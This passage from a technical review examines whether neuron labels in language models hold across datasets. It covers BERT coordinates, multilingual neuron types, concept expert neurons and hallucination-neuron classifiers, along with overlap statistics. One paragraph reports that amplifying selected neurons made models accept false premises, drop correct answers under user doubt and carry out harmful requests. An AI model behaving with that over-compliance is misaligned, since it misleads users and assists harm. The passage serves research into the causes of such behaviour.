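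Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 coordinates. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. The three questions that appeared most often all contained quoted titles or lyrics, much like the top questions for neuron 221, so the "song" pattern may reflect odd Quora questions more than that coordinate. The changes of meaning persisted when the researchers left out the furthest 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers don't fully explain them. Still, anyone reading top examples can easily check for outliers by counting how many other neurons have the same texts in their lists.

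The third cause is annotator error. The six annotators recorded an average of between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per list. They did not all read the same lists, but a gap that wide suggests some saw patterns much more readily than others.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as dosage:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more sentences about dosage.
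- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset lies. It might separate dosage from other subjects in forum questions but not in novels.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about dosage form a cluster, but they don't become steadily more common along any line.

An unqualified label such as "dosage neuron" implies that the neuron's concept is global. If the concept is only dataset-level, the label is still correct for that dataset but should include the dataset's name. If the concept is local, the neuron's top examples may all come from the dosage cluster by coincidence.

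The researchers looked for global and dataset-level concepts by counting words. For each coordinate, they sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. A random order would produce a steady change 1.7% of the time. They tested 915 words and symbols that were common in all four datasets.

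| Where the change was steady | Share of word–coordinate pairs |
|---|---|
| In a given dataset | 23–30% |
| In both of two given datasets | 7–11% |
| In all of three given datasets | 3–4% |
| In all four datasets | 1.9% |

Some of these relationships are global. In 1.6% of all pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four datasets. Based on the single-dataset rates, we would expect this in only about 0.06% of pairs if the datasets were unrelated. But only about 6% of the relationships that hold in a given dataset hold in the same direction in all four.

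Relationships can also reverse from one dataset to another. When a word's frequency changed steadily in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, the two changes went in opposite directions about 20% of the time. Between the two datasets drawn from Wikipedia, this happened only about 2% of the time. Testing a label on a second dataset from a similar source is therefore a much weaker check than testing it on a different kind of writing.

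The quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are" changed steadily along the most coordinates. They distinguish questions, dialogue and definitions better than they distinguish topics. Common words also have more reliable counts, so the test may miss global concepts that depend on rarer words, such as "dose".

A global concept can also be hard to see in top examples. If a direction combines ten concepts, each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and a reader would find no pattern. Failing to find a pattern in the top examples is therefore only weak evidence that a direction has no meaning.

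### Whether the result applies to MLP neurons

The study covers one old model, and its units differ from MLP neurons in that no nonlinearity acts separately on each of the 768 coordinates. There is therefore less reason to expect single coordinates to have meanings, and random directions might do worse against MLP neurons. The difference is easy to overlook. For example, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) includes the BERT study in a survey of research on feed-forward layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe that the same thing happens in earlier layers, but they checked only layers 2 and 7, and only informally.

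Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work may avoid the problem. They studied next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons that promote one token because their output weights closely match its vector. They expect these neurons to promote the same token whatever the context. They also took their prompts from the Pile, which combines many datasets. They examined 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head that activates it. The top prompts for every pair came from at least two of the Pile's datasets, and for 37 pairs they came from three to five.

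The first argument supports labelling a neuron by its output rather than its input. One of their neurons promotes "number". One attention head activates it in rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases such as "account number". The output label holds in both contexts, but an input label would have to describe two different patterns.

The second argument is weaker. The texts in a pooled ranking come from whichever sources activate the neuron most, so the ranking can hide what the neuron does on the others. In the BERT study, pooling the four datasets would often have produced a list of texts from only one or two of them. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's strongest activations might all come from one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations.

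Liu and colleagues also pooled top examples from chat logs and web text when they described neurons with NeuronScope. Some neurons for which they found several meanings might therefore have one meaning in chats and another on web pages. Listing the top examples separately for each source would show whether this is so, and the lists can be made from the same activations.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full BERT design, with separate datasets and random directions, on the MLP neurons of a current model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent review, still uses the 2021 figures. The closest evidence comes from Dravid and colleagues' two JavaScript neurons, which had similar top examples on the Pile but behaved very differently on a separate collection of code.

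### Labels that change from one input to the next

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, found that labels can change even within one dataset. They studied MLP neurons, mainly in the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B, using test items translated into ten languages. For each item, they checked whether a neuron's activation at the last token was above zero, and gave the neuron one of four types:

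- all-shared, if it was active in all ten languages
- partial-shared, if it was active in several but not all
- specific, if it was active in only one
- non-activated, if it was active in none

In a task with 348 items about the capitals of countries, almost no neuron kept the same type on every item, and fewer than 10% of non-activated neurons stayed inactive on all of them. The results for the other tasks were similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neuron's type depends on the meaning of the input, contrary to earlier work that gave each neuron one fixed type.

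Much of this instability would occur even if each neuron's preferences were fixed, partly because keeping a type on every item is a very strict requirement. A neuron with an independent 99% chance of getting its usual type on each item would have only a 3% chance of keeping it on all 348.

Second, a single item is weak evidence of a neuron's preferences. The table shows three invented neurons that have no language preference, because each is active at the same rate in all ten languages, independently for each translation.

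| Activation rate in every language | All-shared | Partial-shared | Specific | Non-activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 98.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

All three would look equally unselective under LAPE, the entropy of activation rates across languages. Yet the first would count as "specific" on 39% of items, each time to whichever language happened to activate it. Real translations share a meaning, so a neuron's responses to them are not independent. The all-shared and non-activated types will therefore be more common than in the table, but a neuron's type would still vary from item to item.

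The study therefore doesn't refute labels that describe a neuron's average behaviour. To test those labels, a researcher could split the items in half, calculate each neuron's activation rate for every language in each half, and check whether the rates agree. For medical prompts, the same test would use sub-types instead of languages.

A neuron's type also depended on the task. More neurons were partial-shared or specific on the questions about capitals, while far more were all-shared on the other tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks themselves, but the prompts also differed. In one of the other tasks, every prompt ended by asking whether a statement was "true", "false" or "inconclusive", and in another, every prompt ended in "Answer:". Since the researchers recorded activations only at the last token, some all-shared neurons may have responded to these fixed endings. Rewording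 the endings would test this.

The types did predict which neurons mattered for the answers. On the true-or-false task in German, setting the all-shared neurons (about 10% of all neurons) to zero reduced accuracy from 41.8% to 3.5%, while removing a random 15% left it unchanged. But the comparison is uneven, because about 77% of neurons were inactive in all ten languages on a typical item, so most neurons in a random set would be inactive too. Guessing among the three answers would also score far above 3.5%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. A fairer comparison would use random sets of neurons that were equally active on the same items.

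### Stable sets of neurons for a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, report much more stability. For a concept such as "cat", they looked for expert neurons, which are units whose activation separates sentences about that concept from sentences about other concepts. These units include outputs of both attention and MLP blocks. They scored each unit by average precision, as Harada and Hamada did for personality traits, and counted it as an expert if it scored above a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

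The researchers tested stability on GPT-2 with concepts from 50 pairs of words. Three language models each wrote 7,000 sentences per concept, half from prompts for stories and half from prompts for factual descriptions. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 500 of these sentences, repeated each draw eight times, and compared the resulting sets of experts. The Jaccard similarity was about 0.8, so two sets of equal size shared about 89% of their members. Using more than 300 sentences increased the overlap only slightly.

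*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina et al., 2026), the later version of the paper, describes the representations as "stable across models and datasets". The test in the 2025 version supports a narrower claim. Each comparison used sentence samples that the same model had written from the same two kinds of prompt. The overlap was similarly high for all three models that wrote sentences, but this doesn't show that GPT-4's sentences select the same neurons as sentences from another model or from Wikipedia.

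Presumably, almost all the sentences about cats contain the word "cat". A neuron that responds only to that word would be an expert in every sample, so a stable set of experts could consist largely of lexical-phrasing neurons. A stricter test would use sentences that describe cats without naming them.

The three studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict one another.

| Study | What is labelled | What changes | What must stay the same | Result |
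|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | One coordinate of a sentence vector | The dataset | The pattern a reader finds | 2.5 patterns per coordinate |
| Wang and colleagues | One MLP neuron | The test item | The neuron's type on every item | Almost no neuron keeps its type |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | A set of units for one concept | The sample of generated sentences | Which units pass the threshold | Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 |

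A neuron could meet the third standard but fail the first. For example, a neuron that responds to the letters "cat" in any word would reliably separate generated sentences about cats from sentences about other concepts. But in computing manuals, its top examples might include "concatenate" and "category", and a reader who saw them might give the neuron a different label.

Fedzechkina and colleagues' work on hierarchies comes closer to testing whether a generalist neuron keeps its label on other text. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found the units that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah". If those four animals are the sub-types, these units would be generalists for animals. The researchers then checked how many of these units were also experts for "animal", using sentences written about that concept.

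The overlap between general concepts and their specific ones was only 42%, ranging from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. It was below 10% when the researchers paired each general concept with a random collection of specific ones, so the overlap was not chance. But for animals, most of the units that responded to all four sub-types did not pass the same threshold on text about animals in general. Some may have narrowly missed it, and others may respond to something the four animals share but animals in general do not, such as being four-legged mammals.

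### Sampling error and a change of corpus

Two samples from the same source can produce different labels by chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to measure this variation for image models. They repeatedly resample the images, choose the best-fitting concept each time, and report a set of plausible concepts instead of a single one. Researchers could do the same with texts and might find, for example, that "dosage" and "quantities" fit a neuron almost equally well.

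They also calculate how large a sample needs to be. Suppose a researcher uses the AUC, which is 0.5 at chance level, to measure how well a label fits a neuron. If n is the number of texts and ρ is the share that the label describes, then with 95% probability the measured AUC is wrong by no more than

√( ln 40 / (2 × ρ × (1 − ρ) × n) )

With 1,000 texts, half of them about dosage, the limit on the error in the AUC is 0.09. If only 1% are about dosage, the limit is 0.43, so a neuron with a measured AUC of 0.9 might be no better than chance. A sample of general web text would need about 25,000 texts to bring the limit back to 0.09. The real error will usually be smaller than the limit, but the formula shows why a rare sub-type needs a sample chosen by subject.

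The guarantee holds only for new text from the same source. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to markings used by one hospital. New samples of that hospital's images would confirm the wrong label every time, but testing the neuron on another hospital's images could reveal the error.

To retest a dosage label from a forum, a researcher could collect hospital leaflets and novels, and have people mark passages about dosage and about other subjects before anyone sees the activations. The label stays fixed, and the activations stay on the neuron's original scale. The results could then fall into one of three patterns:

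- The dosage passages activate the neuron about as strongly as the forum questions did, and the other passages do not. The label holds on the new text.
- Neither kind of passage activates the neuron. The label may apply only to the forum, or the neuron may respond to the way people ask questions there. Rewriting some leaflet passages as forum questions would help to separate these explanations.
- The dosage passages activate the neuron, but so do others, such as recipes. The label is too narrow, and "quantities" might fit better.

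The researcher should run the whole procedure, including choosing labels from the forum text, on random combinations of neurons from the same layer. If these combinations keep their labels on the leaflets as often as single neurons do, the result is not evidence that single neurons are the right units to label.

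## Whether the same neurons are selected from other datasets

When Bolukbasi and colleagues retested neuron 221 in BERT, they started from a neuron and asked what it responded to on other text. Many studies work in the opposite direction. They start from a behaviour, such as giving false answers, and use a rule to select the neurons that best predict it. A second dataset then allows two different tests:

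- Apply the same rule to the second dataset and check whether it selects the same neurons.
- Keep the neurons from the first dataset and check whether they still predict the behaviour on the second.

A set of neurons can pass one test and fail the other. Several teams have applied these tests to neurons that predict hallucination, which is when a language model produces plausible but false statements.

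### A rule for selecting hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. They put each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, to the model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that gave the answer itself.
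3. For each neuron, they calculated its average contribution to the MLP block's output at those words:

contribution = |a| × length of w_out / length of the block's whole output

4. They trained a logistic regression to recognise false answers from the contributions of all the neurons. This classifier gives each neuron a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

They trained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which means that it minimises

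prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which contribute more to false answers, are called "H-neurons". They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B had about nine. The formula ignores the sign of the activation, so it counts a neuron's positive and negative activations together.

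The researchers then tested the classifier on new TriviaQA questions and three other datasets: NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine. Each test set had equal numbers of true and false responses, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy with the selected neurons, then with the random ones.

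| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
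| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, the selected neurons beat random ones by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than peculiarities of one dataset.

The results for invented things are harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons did worse than random neurons and worse than guessing, although the paper claims an advantage in all settings. The high scores may also come from the classifier separating answers from refusals, because the only truthful response to a question about an invented medicine is to say that it is unknown. That would be an easy task, and even random neurons in Mistral 7B reached 80.9%.

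### What changing the neurons did

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt, and carried out harmful requests. The effect was somewhat stronger in the three smaller models, and in some cases compliance fell again as the factor increased further.

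The researchers therefore describe the neurons as encoding "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one result. The main experiment doesn't compare them with random neurons scaled in the same way, so some of the change could have occurred whichever neurons were scaled. The researchers acknowledge that simple scaling isn't enough to control hallucination.

### Transfer to other subjects

All the real questions in that study were open-ended factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They trained an L1 classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The table gives the average AUC when classifiers were tested on the dataset they were trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

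| Subject | Form of the answer | AUC on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free text | 0.861 |
| Law | One of five options | 0.796 |
| Finance (sentiment of a phrase) | One of three classes | 0.811 |
| Science | One of four options | 0.802 |
| Moral judgement | One of two classes | 0.846 |
| Faults in program code | One of two classes | 0.585 |

The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the same dataset and 0.563 on the others, losing 78% of their advantage over chance. The drop was at least 0.16 in every model. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature, that different subjects involve different neurons, and that a detector needs recalibrating for each subject.

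The paper's table suggests another explanation, the form of the answer, which changes along with the subject. Law and science transferred to each other better than any other pair, with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.722. The paper attributes this to shared logical reasoning, but these are also the only two datasets with multiple-choice questions. A theme that always appears in one template is confounded in the same way.

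Answer format could also explain why some classifiers did much worse than chance. In Nemotron-Mini 4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, and Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons that predict errors in one subject predict correct answers in the other. But if the model's errors are mostly wrong "yes" answers on code and wrong "no" answers on morality, a classifier that merely recognised "yes" would do better than chance on code and worse than chance on morality. The code classifier's score of 0.563 on its own dataset gives little reason to think it had learned to recognise errors.

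The study also doesn't report how many neurons the six selections had in common, so it doesn't directly test the claim that different subjects involve different neurons. Retraining each classifier with five random seeds on the same dataset gave selections with an average Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by all members) of 0.467. Two equally large sets with that similarity share about 64% of their members, so more than a third of the selected neurons changed even when the subject stayed the same.

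Transfer can also fail within one subject and one task. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had models list references on computer science topics, and trained a separate probe to detect errors in each part of a reference, such as the author, title or year. In Qwen2.5 32B, the probes had AUCs of 0.812 to 0.922 on the part they were trained on and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. These probes used the model's internal vectors rather than neurons. One probe saw only names and another only digits, so the poor transfer may again reflect the form of the text as well as the kind of error.

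### A direct comparison of the selected sets

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on three datasets of open-ended questions, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 neurons. Its method labels whole responses rather than individual words, and selected only two to ten neurons per dataset. Gao and colleagues selected about 35 in Gemma 3 4B, so the size of the set depends heavily on the details of the procedure.

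For Gemma, the classifiers transferred in every direction, though not equally well. Each row shows the AUCs for one classifier.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The sets themselves overlapped much less.

| Datasets | Sizes of the two sets | Shared neurons | Jaccard similarity |
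|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 10 and 8 | 4 | 0.286 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 10 and 4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 8 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two tests contrast most clearly on the last pair, NQ-Open and BioASQ. The neurons selected from the two datasets did not overlap at all, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

A classifier used as a detector also needs a cut-off, which the AUC does not depend on, and the cut-offs transferred badly. With its original cut-off, the NQ-Open classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on true and false answers) of only 54% on BioASQ. The BioASQ classifier scored 50% on both other datasets, no better than guessing.

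The other checks concerned selection within a single dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the Jaccard similarity between the selected sets averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. They also ranked neurons with an L2 penalty, which uses squared weights instead of absolute ones. When they took the same number of top neurons under L2 as they had selected with L1, the two sets shared between 0% and 25% of their neurons.

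Cavus and colleagues say that their results "refine rather than refute" the original claim. In their view, a small set of neurons can detect hallucination and has some causal effect, but other neurons could do the same.

The evidence for the causal effect is weaker than the evidence for detection. Setting the selected neurons to zero in Gemma reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons reduced accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, but zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a larger change. The significance tests compared zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons.

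It is also odd that removing "hallucination neurons" made the answers less accurate. This may be because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including those that contribute more to true answers. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero, the rate of false answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

### Why different sets can predict equally well

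Suppose neurons A and B have almost the same activation on every answer, and both are more active on false ones. A classifier that needs a total weight of 1 on this signal can divide it in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Prediction | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Same | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Same | 1 | 1 |

The L2 penalty favours dividing the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same in all three rows, so a tiny difference between A and B in the training data determines which one the classifier keeps. If A fits slightly better on TriviaQA and B on BioASQ, the two selections have no neurons in common. The TriviaQA classifier still works on BioASQ, because A rises and falls with B there too.

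With five such pairs, and an even chance of selecting either neuron in each, two selections would have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.36. The low overlaps in Gemma could therefore arise even if the same ten neurons carried the signal in every dataset, or they could arise because the datasets involve different neurons. Comparing the L1 sets cannot distinguish these explanations. A correlation of 0.7 is also much weaker than the correlation in this example, since two neurons correlated at 0.7 share only about half of their variance.

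*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) compared selected and random neurons from one layer in each of four models, using medical questions. The selected neurons were better predictors mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage disappeared at around 300. In BioMistral 7B, 500 random neurons had an AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for all the neurons in the layer. None of the changes the researchers made to the selected neurons reliably reduced hallucination.

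In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) selected neurons on CounterFact, a dataset of facts, then trained new classifiers for those neurons on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. The classifiers did about as well as ones that used the model's internal vectors. But random sets of neurons were also competitive unless the sets were very small. Success on the new datasets is therefore weak evidence for the original selection, because a retrained classifier can perform well with almost any few thousand neurons.

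These results don't contradict the advantage over random neurons that Gao and colleagues found, because most of their sets were small. The results also show that a transfer test needs random sets of the same size for comparison, and that its result applies only to that size.

Chen and colleagues combined an elastic net with stability selection, which should give more stable selections. The elastic net uses both L1 and L2 penalties, which encourages the classifier to keep correlated neurons together. Stability selection repeats the fit on many random parts of the data and keeps the neurons that are selected often. Stability selection alone could drop both neurons A and B, for example if each were selected in half of the fits and the threshold were 60%.

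Suppressing the selected neurons reduced citation errors, while removing random neurons did not. But a selection that is stable within one dataset may change on another, so it is still necessary to compare selections across datasets.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap figure means little without the value that chance would produce. If two random sets each contain a share p of all neurons, they have p² of the neurons in common, and together they cover 2p − p². The expected Jaccard similarity is therefore approximately

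p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

In Gemma, random sets of 10 and 8 neurons would share only 0.0002 neurons on average, so the four shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ are far beyond chance. Repeated selections from the same dataset reached a similarity of only 0.45 to 0.69, so the best achievable value is well below 1. The similarity of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is therefore about half of what a repeat on one dataset would give. Differences in set size also limit similarity, which cannot exceed 0.4 for a set of 10 and a set of 4.

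Large sets of neurons overlap much more by chance than small ones. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, describe a system that saves memory on small devices by loading only some of a model's neurons. To find out whether different tasks need different neurons, they ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B by absolute activation and took the top 40%. The selected neurons overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% between groups of ten prompts from the same task, and by 24% to 26% between question answering, summarisation and translation. They conclude that each task has its own specialised neurons as well as some shared ones.

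The paper gives no formula for overlap, and the meaning of 24% to 26% depends on which one the researchers used.

| Possible definition | Two random 40% sets | Highest possible value | What 24–26% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 25% | 100% | No more overlap than chance |
| Share of one set that is also in the other | 40% | 100% | Less overlap than chance |
| Shared neurons as a share of all neurons | 16% | 40% | 60–65% of each set is shared |

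The first two readings are hard to believe because some neurons have large activations on almost any text, so two tasks should share more of their top 40% than random sets do. The same paper reports that the top 40% sets for the same kinds of task overlap by 68% to 72%, and presents this as evidence of a common core. Switching between the first two definitions cannot reconcile the two results, because a 70% share of each set corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 54%.

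The third reading brings them closest together, but it requires a different definition for the overlap within a task, since 58.6% is above the 40% maximum. If 58.6% is a share of each set, the overlap is almost the same within and between tasks, and the evidence for specialised neurons largely disappears. The definition has to be settled before anyone uses these percentages to call neurons general or task-specific.

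A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by shuffling the prompts. Suppose 100 prompts about dosage and 100 about symptoms select two sets of neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.55. The researcher pools the 200 prompts, splits them at random into two groups of 100, selects neurons for each group, and repeats this many times. If the similarity between shuffled groups is usually about 0.56, the two sub-types activate much the same neurons, but if it is usually about 0.80, the sub-types differ in which neurons they activate. Unlike the formula for random sets, this comparison accounts for neurons that are active on every prompt.

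### Generalists or selective for one subject

If sub-types are defined by question subject, a generalist hallucination neuron should be more active on false answers than on true ones in every subject, while a selective neuron should show this difference in only one, such as medicine. The studies described here either test classifiers that combine neurons or record which neurons the rule selected, but they don't report this comparison for each selected neuron.

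Neither result can replace a test of the neuron itself. A classifier may work in medicine because of one neuron and in history because of another. If the rule selects a neuron only on TriviaQA, that neuron may be just as informative on BioASQ, where the rule may have selected a correlated neuron instead.

Neuron 4146 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B is the strongest candidate for a generalist. Cavus and colleagues found it in the selections from both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma's selection from BioASQ. It was not in the selection from NQ-Open. They did not remove it on its own to measure its effect, and they suggest it may merely represent a larger group of correlated neurons.

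To label such a neuron, a researcher could calculate, for each subject, the AUC of its activation for distinguishing false answers from true ones. Using open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same legal, medical and scientific questions would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the answer format. The researcher should run the same test on the neuron's correlated partners and on matched random neurons.

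The false answers also need to be as similar as possible to the true ones in other respects. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably involve more obscure people and places than questions it always gets right. A neuron that responds to rare names could then predict false answers in general knowledge, medicine and law, and look like a generalist hallucination neuron. To rule this out, the researcher could add questions about obscure names that the model answers correctly and questions about famous names that it gets wrong. A neuron that responds to rare names would be active only on the first group, and a hallucination neuron only on the second.
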